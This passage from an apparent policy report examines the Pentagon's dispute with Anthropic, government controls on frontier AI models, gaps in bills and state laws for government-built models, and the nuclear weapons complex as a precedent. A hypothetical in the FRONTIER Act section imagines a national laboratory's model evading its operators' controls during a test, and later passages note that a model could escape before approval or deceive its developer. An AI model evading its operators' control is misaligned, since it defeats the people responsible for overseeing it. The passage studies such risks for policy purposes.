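Outsiders have limited means of checking such descriptions against the contracts. The Intercept had to sue for more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the release includes one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely say no. A model trained to refuse less will carry out more requests that break a contract, so compliance depends even more on the people using the model.

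### Whether a vendor should set limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise argued that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company (CGTN, 2026). The argument is strong, because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a programme's money, but the public has no comparable power over Amodei. A company that forbids autonomous weapons now could later forbid help to an unpopular ally. Soldiers cannot pause an operation while a supplier's lawyers decide whether the terms allow it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, stresses this uncertainty in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), though he accepts that a company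 may criticise the government and decline its business.

This is a strong argument against giving a supplier a say in each operation, as Michael said Anthropic wanted. It is weaker against fixed terms that both sides agree in advance. A manufacturer may refuse to certify an engine for conditions it hasn't tested, and Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was partly that kind of limit. If the terms don't suit the Pentagon, it can buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover. Democratic control of the military is a good reason to let the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why a contractor that wasn't using Claude for military work should have had to stop using it.

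Anthropic's strongest argument is that a promise to keep to "lawful" uses restrains an agency only as far as the law does. Many of the statutes and court rulings on surveillance predate the technology, as the case of data brokers shows most clearly.

### Location data from a broker

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to know who has been attending political protests.

1. A weather app records a phone's position every few minutes and sells the records to a data broker. The records identify the phone by an advertising number, not by its owner's name.
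2. The agency buys the records, along with those of millions of other phones in the United States. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a customer's location history from a phone company. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it bought.
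3. An analyst can work out who owns a phone by seeing where it spends the night and looking up the address. If this takes an hour, the agency will do it only for people it has some reason to suspect.
4. An AI model does the same for every phone. It adds browsing and shopping records from other brokers, along with public social media posts, and writes a profile of each owner that covers their religion, health, friends and politics.
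5. An official asks for everyone who attended a particular protest and works for the federal government. The model produces the list in minutes.

Nobody has tapped a phone or searched a house, and the agency's lawyers can describe each step as a purchase or a search of records it already holds. Before AI, the main protection was that analysts had too little time to do this to everyone. Whether Parnell was right that mass surveillance is illegal therefore depends on what he meant by the term. The law forbids intercepting Americans' calls in bulk without any court's approval, but it is much less certain that it forbids analysing data that anyone can buy.

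The law would still offer some protection. Punishing people on the list for protesting would violate the First Amendment, and Pentagon rules limit what its intelligence agencies may keep about Americans. A court might also extend *Carpenter* to purchased data, since the ruling relied on how much a location history reveals about a person's life. But few people would learn that they had grounds to sue, so under an "all lawful uses" clause the agency's own lawyers would in practice decide what the model may do. Under Anthropic's terms, the search would have broken the contract even if the agency's lawyers approved it, although Anthropic could not have seen the search.

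Supporters of the Pentagon can answer that updating old laws is a job for Congress. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. On this view, a supplier that bans the practice by contract imposes a policy that Congress did not enact. The complaint is reasonable if the supplier has no competitors, but if there are several, it implies that a company must help with anything the law doesn't forbid, which is not normally a condition of selling software.

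### How long the limits lasted

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two bans for about two years, but that agreement ended three days after Hegseth set his deadline. Replacing Claude took much longer. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that 90 percent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to move by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic had leverage only because Claude was hard to replace. The next supplier will probably have less, since under NSPM-11 agencies are to buy from several companies.

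Suppliers could hold out longer if they all insisted on the same limits. Some of their staff might want them to, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But the September ruling makes refusal riskier, because a company that turns down a contract term could now be excluded from the Pentagon's whole supply chain as well as lose the contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, calls the decision troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors.

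Even a complete victory in court would not restore the bans. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her earlier injunction did not require it to keep using Claude. Anthropic may have a better chance of setting terms if it has a model that the government badly wants. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model while the Pentagon was defending the blacklist in court.

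## US controls on private frontier models, and whether they reach the government

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. By August the federal government had a large say in when companies could release such models to the public, although Congress had passed no law giving it that role. Bills before Congress would write this kind of control into law, and three states have enacted milder rules. Nearly all of these measures apply to companies that sell or share a model. They usually do not cover a federal agency that builds its own, and an agency that uses a company's model may get it before anyone else.

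### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after shelving a draft in May. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that, before that draft, some officials had publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new medicines.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a process in which every step is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners",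 whom the developer and the government choose together.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This is narrower than the explicit ban on an "FDA for AI" approach that Tech Policy Press describes, because it covers only powers created by that section, and a later clause preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those existing powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

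### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June the department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. According to the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose at the time. The concern turned out to be a weakness in the models' safeguards.

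The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

The withdrawal was temporary. Anthropic introduced successors to both models in November, and the public can use the new version of Fable. How the controls ended is less clear. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* after the framework was reportedly finished in August. The article describes the controls' effect but not the terms on which the department relaxed them.

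### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

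The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI must have taken note. This is plausible. Altman's message shows that OpenAI would have preferred to launch openly, but not why it agreed to wait. Some companies had cooperated before any such threat. Several, including Google and Microsoft, agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

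### An unpublished framework and a new task force

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August but had not published it by mid-October. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies, which critics accused of revealing very little about how they test frontier models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, such as which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

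In October Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By late that month it was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation was proposing that companies also be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

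Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Executive Order 14409 contains no auditing requirement, so the deadline must depend on some other legal authority or on the companies' cooperation. The deadline applies to developers, so officials would need a separate instruction to get an outside auditor for a model that an intelligence agency had built or modified, even though the head of the task force also oversees the intelligence agencies.

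### Who gets early access, and who tests them

The NSA gained the most from the June order. It decides which models are covered, and it helped design the access arrangements, along with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. CISA must also help other agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

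A week before the export controls, Trump had told security agencies in a memorandum, NSPM-11, to adopt the most advanced models without delay. The Commerce directive was aimed at foreign nationals, so it gave those agencies no obvious reason to stop using Fable or Mythos. It is not publicly established which agencies, if any, kept access after Anthropic disabled the models. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos in April, when most of the public could not.

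The order requires officials to assess whether a model is good at hacking, which determines how carefully a company should release it. It doesn't require anyone to assess what an agency such as the NSA might do with the same model, or whether the agency could keep it under control. NSPM-11 directs security agencies to test their AI, but the agencies judge the results themselves. No other body can hold back their use of a model the way the government held back GPT-5.6.

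The order could limit what the government does with a model during the early-access period, because developers are to provide access under "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and use. A requirement on use might restrict officials to testing or permit much more. The terms are presumably in the framework or in agreements with individual companies, so the public cannot check them.

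If the NSA received a covered model and used it to discover a serious flaw in a common type of router, it could tell the manufacturer, perhaps through the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 also created. It could instead keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign networks, since the agency both protects systems and breaks into them. The government already has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but the order does not mention it or require officials to report the flaws they find to the clearinghouse.

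### The case for early access

For defenders to use a dangerous model before attackers can, someone has to receive it first. A model that finds thousands of software flaws does the most harm if criminals get it on the same day as the hospitals and banks at risk. A month's delay gives suppliers time to write patches, and the government can coordinate the work across companies that do not normally share information about flaws. Anthropic held back Mythos for similar reasons before any official asked it to.

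The government also has information that developers lack. A classified benchmark can test a model against attack methods that the NSA does not want to publish, and intelligence officials may know which weaknesses an adversary is trying to exploit. Critics accept part of this argument. The senators who signed the August letter wrote that the federal government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". The Center for American Progress concedes that the June controls may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have imposed similar ones.

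These arguments justify early access for testing and defence, but they don't explain why an agency should be allowed to use the model for other work before the public can, or why nobody should check whether it does.

### Secrecy and missing legal authority

Publishing the benchmark could show attackers which abilities to look for, which is a good reason to keep it secret. Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify, because developers and the public could know how long a review may last, who decides and how to appeal without learning anything about a particular flaw.

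According to the Center for American Progress, the administration has created a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. The individual steps are easier to defend, because Commerce relied on export-control law, though the senators call that authority infrequently used, and officials need no statute to ask OpenAI for a delay. But a company considering refusing such a request now knows that another department can take its product off the market overnight. Together, the two powers may work much like a licence, but with no published standard for the company to meet.

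The think tank also worries about favouritism. In its hypothetical example, the administration designates the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but refuses the Democrats. A president could also delay one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps because the president's family has invested in the rival. The article gives no evidence that either has happened, and much of the think tank's distrust comes from the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, including the supply-chain designation. But the present system would make such favouritism hard to detect.

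LawAI concluded from the June episode that Congress needed to address the security risks of advanced AI in a transparent and legally sound way. It considered the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by two relatively junior House members, the best attempt so far, but doubted it would become law soon.

### The bills in Congress and the state laws

By early December Congress had several alternatives, and three states had enacted laws.

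| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Transparency duties, outside verification and a power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and safety standards |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in 2025 | Government testing before a model reaches the market |
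| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with independent annual audits from 2028 |

Hashim and colleagues say that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Under the bill, independent organisations would examine the models, and developers would need approval to release them. A model that its developer never releases would therefore apparently not need approval.

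The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by having evaluators test a model before a company uses it internally as well as before release. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, could require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight over their AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research.

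*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' statement introducing the bill's outline, discusses companies and AI labs but does not mention models that agencies build for themselves. These models would be fairly easy to add now, since the bill is still a draft and Representative Don Beyer has asked experts for comments. The rule on internal use would suit a government laboratory better than a rule on release, because the laboratory may never release anything.

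Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, propose a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part if their systems were trained with more than a set amount of computing power (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The programme's purpose is to give Congress empirical data for overseeing AI (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). In September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

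### The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for federal activity

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. The July House text explicitly addresses federal activity.

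Many of the bill's duties depend on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

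The exclusion could matter even when a private company owns the model. If the military lawfully used a commercial model to attack an enemy's network, and the attack could spread to civilian hospitals, that danger would not count as a catastrophic risk. The company would therefore not have to cover it in its safety framework, and the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order because of it. The definition of catastrophic risk still covers unlawful activity.

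Under the bill, a company could keep work for an intelligence agency secret from the public but not from the regulator. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's uses, restrictions and risks by the time it deploys the model. It may postpone publication if it supplies the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, but it must still send the report to an under secretary of commerce by the time of deployment. A developer may also redact published reports to protect national security, provided that the under secretary receives the full version.

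The bill would also limit the government's power over companies. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of each order.

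The bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. If it had been law in June, Commerce could still have used export controls for other purposes, but not as a substitute for that procedure. Developers would gain considerable protection from arbitrary decisions. The exclusion for lawful federal activity would spare agencies from orders about risks that their own operations created.

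### A classified model that nobody sells

Suppose a national laboratory in California trains a model to help design nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owns the laboratory and a private contractor runs it, as is usual. Training takes more than 10^26 operations, enough for the model to count as a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act if the bill's other conditions are met. The laboratory keeps the model on a classified network and never sells it. During a test, the model evades its operators' controls.

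The July text of the FRONTIER Act arguably does not cover a model on a closed government network, because the bill applies only to models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The developer must also operate in such commerce, which is doubtful for the government but more likely for a contractor. Courts tend to assume that a statute does not bind the government unless Congress makes that clear, and the bill does not list federal agencies as developers.

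If the contractor did count as the developer, its payments from the government might lift it over the bill's revenue threshold. It still might not have to publish a report on the model, because the bill defines deployment as giving a model to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce, and handing it to the department that owns the laboratory may not qualify.

The duty to report incidents, including any loss of control, is the most likely to apply because it has no revenue test. The exclusion for federal activity doesn't remove this duty, because the bill lists loss of control separately from harm caused by a catastrophic risk. The contractor might therefore have to tell the under secretary about the failed test within 72 hours. But its lawyers could reasonably argue that the bill does not apply at all.

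The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to submit a model for testing before putting it on the market, according to Biometric Update. The laboratory has no plans to market its model, so it would have no reason to submit it. If it did, the Department of Energy would be testing a model from one of its own laboratories. That would make the testing less independent, but the programme could test models in secret, so Congress could extend it to government models without creating a new body able to handle nuclear secrets. An inspector from outside the department would still need to check the results.

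California's SB 53 requires prominent AI companies to publish documents on their safety practices and lets them report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). The state attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties. Its definitions closely resemble those in the July FRONTIER Act. Like that act, it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

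The laboratory would find SB 53 easier to avoid. The duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer can count without causing either if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so the Department of Energy could write its contract to protect the contractor. The main duties in New York's law have the same revenue threshold.

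Each of the three texts does not cover the laboratory for a different reason, so each would need a different fix. Removing the FRONTIER Act's exclusion for federal activity would not be enough, because the bill would still depend on commerce. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would need a duty that began with training or internal use. California could not apply SB 53 to the laboratory without permission from Congress, even if it rewrote every definition in the law.

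### Separate bills for the Pentagon

Some members of Congress have tried to regulate the government's AI separately. On 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would require the Pentagon to identify its most consequential uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and cyber operations that affect outside networks.

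Before putting one of these applications into operation, the Pentagon would have to test it under realistic conditions, complete a legal review and establish how operators could shut it down. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would then have to approve it in writing. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress's armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment of each category. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards.

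These duties are closer to licensing than anything in Executive Order 14409, although the Pentagon would still be approving its own systems. They would not solve the problem of the nuclear laboratory, which belongs to the Department of Energy. The Pentagon would need approval if it later used the laboratory's model to select nuclear targets. But the requirement applies to operational missions, and the bill's definition excludes testing and experiments in a controlled environment, so a model could escape its operators before anyone had to seek approval.

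Schiff has also written separate bills for companies and the military. Six months before the MONITOR Act, he introduced the HALO Act, which would regulate the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance, according to his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). The division is partly reasonable, since rules for a battlefield weapon would not suit a chatbot. But if Congress passed only the bill for companies, the government would gain power over private models without accepting new limits on its own use of AI.

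### Why states cannot bind federal agencies

If Congress does not apply AI controls to the federal government, state legislators cannot do so instead. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and the Supreme Court has long held that states may not control the federal government's operations. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), it ruled that Maryland could not tax a bank that Congress had created.

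A century later, in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court applied the same principle to driving licences. Maryland had convicted a post office employee for driving a government mail truck without a state licence. The Court overturned the conviction because the state could not make a federal employee pass its test before he did his job. By the same reasoning, a state could not require the NSA to get approval before using a model, even if every company in the state needed it.

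Private companies that sell to the government have less protection. A state may generally regulate them if it treats them like other companies and does not regulate the government itself. California can therefore apply SB 53 to an AI developer that has a Pentagon contract, except where the law itself yields to federal contracts. It could not impose harsher duties on the developer just because of that contract. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for workers at a federal nuclear site to claim compensation, because the law singled out the federal government and its contractors.

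A contractor that runs a federal facility can resist state regulation more easily than an ordinary supplier can. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a case about a uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court explained that a federally owned facility doing federal work is protected from direct state regulation even when a private company operates it. The contractor at the Californian laboratory could rely on this principle if the state demanded a safety report.

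Congress can give up the protection, but it must do so clearly. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Court held that Kentucky could not require federal installations to get state air-pollution permits, even though the Clean Air Act obliged them to meet state pollution standards. Congress amended the act the next year so that states could require the permits. In 1992, after the Court had ruled that existing law did not let states fine federal facilities over hazardous waste, Congress changed the law to allow it.

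Congress could allow states to enforce AI incident reporting or outside testing at federal laboratories, with special procedures for secrets. The bills from late 2026 let states impose stronger rules than federal ones, but that provision only stops federal law from displacing state law. To make a federal laboratory follow California's rules, Congress would have to explicitly waive the laboratory's immunity.

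## Nuclear and chemical weapons rules: precedents for exempting or binding the state

Congress has opened some federal laboratories and factories in the Department of Energy's nuclear-weapons complex to state enforcement. The complex had supervised its own safety for nearly half a century before then. Its history is probably the longest record of what happens when a government licenses private use of a dangerous technology but exempts its own use.

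### One technology, two supervisors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, control of nuclear materials and the factories that made bombs. In 1954 Congress rewrote the act so that private companies could build reactors under a licence from the commission. The commission was also making weapons and promoting nuclear power, and critics doubted that one agency could both promote an industry and regulate it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split up the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the weapons plants went to a development agency that became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

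From then on, a power company had to satisfy the NRC, which sold no electricity and could refuse a licence, fine the company or shut down the reactor. DOE needed no NRC licence for the reactors that made plutonium for bombs. It wrote the safety rules, paid contractors to run the plants and judged whether the contractors followed the rules, while also having production targets to meet. The exclusion was entity-based, since a company that extracted plutonium from spent fuel for profit would have needed a licence.

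The government's reasons resembled those it now gives for exempting AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), the government shielded the plants from independent oversight during the Cold War to maximise weapons production, and workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm.

### What the plants left behind

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium from 1944 until the late 1980s. Its operators poured contaminated liquid into the ground and kept the worst waste in underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. In December 1949 they deliberately released radioactive iodine over nearby farms and towns in a military experiment. The public did not learn about it until 1986. DOE still has to deal with 54 million gallons of waste in 155 tanks there, according to GAO's *Does Nuclear Waste Cleanup Really have a 'Not in My Backyard' Problem?*,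 published in November 2026.

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb cores. On 6 June 1989, more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it for evidence of illegal waste disposal. Officials later estimated that about 62 pounds of plutonium had collected in the ventilation ducts. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individual at Rockwell or the Department of Energy. The clean-up lasted until 2005 and cost about $7 billion.

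The U.S. Treasury's *Note 14. Environmental and Disposal Liabilities* (2026) puts DOE's environmental liability for the whole complex at $538.6 billion as of 30 September 2025, about four-fifths of the federal government's total. The figure covers some civilian reactor research as well as weapons work, and excludes cleanup costs at sites that have no feasible cleanup method yet. GAO reports a higher DOE estimate of another $641 billion to $840 billion over 75 years at the 15 remaining sites.

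Both figures are uncertain. The accounting firm KPMG could not get enough evidence to support parts of the liability at Hanford and three other sites, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). DOE estimates that finishing the Hanford cleanup will cost between $364 billion and $589.4 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE report* (2025).

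Some people who worked at Hanford are still trying to get compensation. In 2018 Washington State told its agencies to presume that work at the site had caused certain cancers and respiratory illnesses. Giordano and Block (2026) report in *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* that sick workers have filed 102 new claims since 2023 and that DOE did not recommend approving any of them.

### The Oak Ridge ruling

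In 1983 DOE admitted that Y-12, its weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups sued, and the state joined them. They relied partly on the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, which covers federal facilities but does not apply where it is inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act.

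DOE argued that this wording exempted the entire plant. It said that states had no authority over its nuclear activities, that it set its own standards for waste disposal, and that a permit process would expose weapons secrets. Judge Robert Taylor rejected all three arguments in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984). DOE had offered no evidence that a waste permit would reveal secret data. If one ever did, the department could ask the president for an exemption, which it had apparently not done. Taylor held that hazardous-waste law applied to everything at the plant except nuclear and radioactive materials.

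The immediate effect was modest. Taylor ordered DOE to apply for permits but imposed no injunction or fine, partly because Y-12 was essential to the nuclear arsenal and partly because DOE had begun to reduce the pollution. States also remained unable to regulate radioactive waste. A federal appeals court later held that Kentucky could not restrict radioactive waste in a DOE landfill, according to *Sixth Circuit*, a note by the law firm Honigman. But applying hazardous-waste law to weapons plants gave other agencies a reason to inspect them, and some of the charges against Rockwell were brought under that law.

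The presidential exemption that Taylor mentioned covers a particular facility for up to a year at a time, and the president must report it to Congress. President Clinton used it in 1995 for an Air Force site near Groom Lake in Nevada, after workers sued over the burning of toxic waste, and his successors kept renewing it. The workers gained little from this, but the public at least knew that the exemption existed and who had signed it, whereas an AI law that leaves out defence doesn't require anyone to sign an exemption.

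### A board that can only recommend

In 1988 Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a five-member body inside the executive branch but independent of the Department of Energy. It reviews safety standards at the weapons plants, investigates problems and recommends changes. The energy secretary must respond within 45 days, according to the Board's *About Board Recommendations*. Under the U.S. Code (2023), if the secretary rejects a recommendation, the Board must reaffirm or revise it, and the secretary then makes the final decision.

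The Board cannot refuse a licence, impose a fine or close a plant. It is a permanent team of outside experts who can see secret work and report on it to Congress, which the complex had lacked. For most of three decades, DOE gave the Board what it asked for. DOE could still reject the Board's advice, as it did with a 2019 recommendation on the tritium plants at Savannah River. The Board then asked for yearly reports on safety improvements there, and DOE missed the deadline for one in April 2026.

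Cooperation has since broken down. In July 2025 the acting chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, Thomas Summers (2025), told Congress that DOE had not denied the Board any information in the previous six months. A year later the Board (2026) listed eight explicit denials and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". It had been unable to review the electrical testers that technicians use on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas. A stray current from a tester could be extremely dangerous.

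The two agencies disagree about who decides what the Board may see. In a March 2026 memorandum, DOE asserted that the secretary can deny access to anything outside the Board's jurisdiction. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The secretary may deny access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information. The Board seems to have the better reading, since letting DOE set the limits of its own inspection would defeat the purpose of the law. But the Board cannot enforce that reading.

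ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* (2025) reported that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had only one member by November 2025. The U.S. Code's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* sets the quorum at three members, and without a quorum the Board cannot issue formal recommendations. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an activist post on nuclear-news, blames both parties because neither of the last two administrations filled the seats.

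DOE is also rewriting its own rules. In August 2026 it revised 46 directives and cancelled four under Project Velocity, which it presents as a move from checking procedures to judging performance. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released in November, senators asked DOE's inspector general to investigate. They worry that the changes end standardised injury reporting and weaken federal oversight of contractors. The Board could not judge for itself whether having fewer procedures would reduce safety, because DOE had withheld large numbers of draft rules.

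### The power to fine

The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 let states fine federal facilities over hazardous waste. It took effect in October, less than six months after the Supreme Court sided with DOE in *Department of Energy v. Ohio*, a case about the Fernald uranium plant. The act also let the EPA issue orders to other federal agencies. It required DOE to list its mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and to get regulators' approval for its treatment plans.

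New Mexico later used this kind of authority. In February 2014, a drum of waste from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory burst in an underground repository and released radiation. The state could not regulate the radioactivity directly, but the drum's contents had also broken hazardous waste rules. The Board could not have imposed any penalty, but the state proposed $54 million in penalties, and DOE eventually agreed to pay for about $74 million of local projects.

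Outside regulation can also cause delay and expense. GAO's *Nuclear Waste*, an October 2026 report, cites experts who think some states have exceeded their authority by regulating the radioactive part of DOE's waste, adding years and billions of dollars to the clean-up. At Hanford, DOE and Washington State disagree about how to treat waste that commercial sites in other states might accept with less treatment. The problem comes from dividing responsibility for the same waste between two regulators, so a secrecy exemption would not solve it. Lawmakers could create a similar problem by giving one body authority over a military AI model and another body authority over the computers it runs on.

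### Whether self-supervision was the cause

The exemption does not explain all of this, since companies with licences had accidents too. Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, four years after the NRC began work. At West Valley, in New York State, a private company extracted plutonium and uranium from spent fuel under a federal licence, then left behind about 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid that governments have spent billions cleaning up.

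Dates also complicate the comparison. Until 1974, the same commission ran the weapons plants and licensed private reactors, and much of the damage at Hanford came before then. Engineers knew less about waste in the 1940s, and making plutonium is a dirtier process than running a power station. The US Navy is also exempt, needing no NRC licence for the reactors in its ships and submarines, yet it has run them since the 1950s without a reported reactor accident. A strict internal culture can evidently do much to prevent accidents, although the navy has an unusually strong reason to be careful because its crews live beside the reactors.

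Self-supervision is a better explanation for how long the problems lasted and how little the public knew. Three Mile Island became a national scandal within days, and the NRC rewrote its rules. Hanford's neighbours waited more than 36 years to learn about the iodine release. Prosecutors could not have brought the hazardous-waste charges at Rocky Flats if DOE's reading of the law had prevailed.

The boundary between the two systems is moving again. DOE can authorise some privately built reactors itself, and a Senate committee urged it to work with the NRC, "not in circumvention" of the NRC's licensing powers, according to the Energy Communities Alliance. The American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) describes House Democrats raising reports that an official on loan from DOE had told NRC leaders to expect to give blanket approval to DOE and Pentagon reactors.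 A licensing body can therefore become less independent without a change in the law.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

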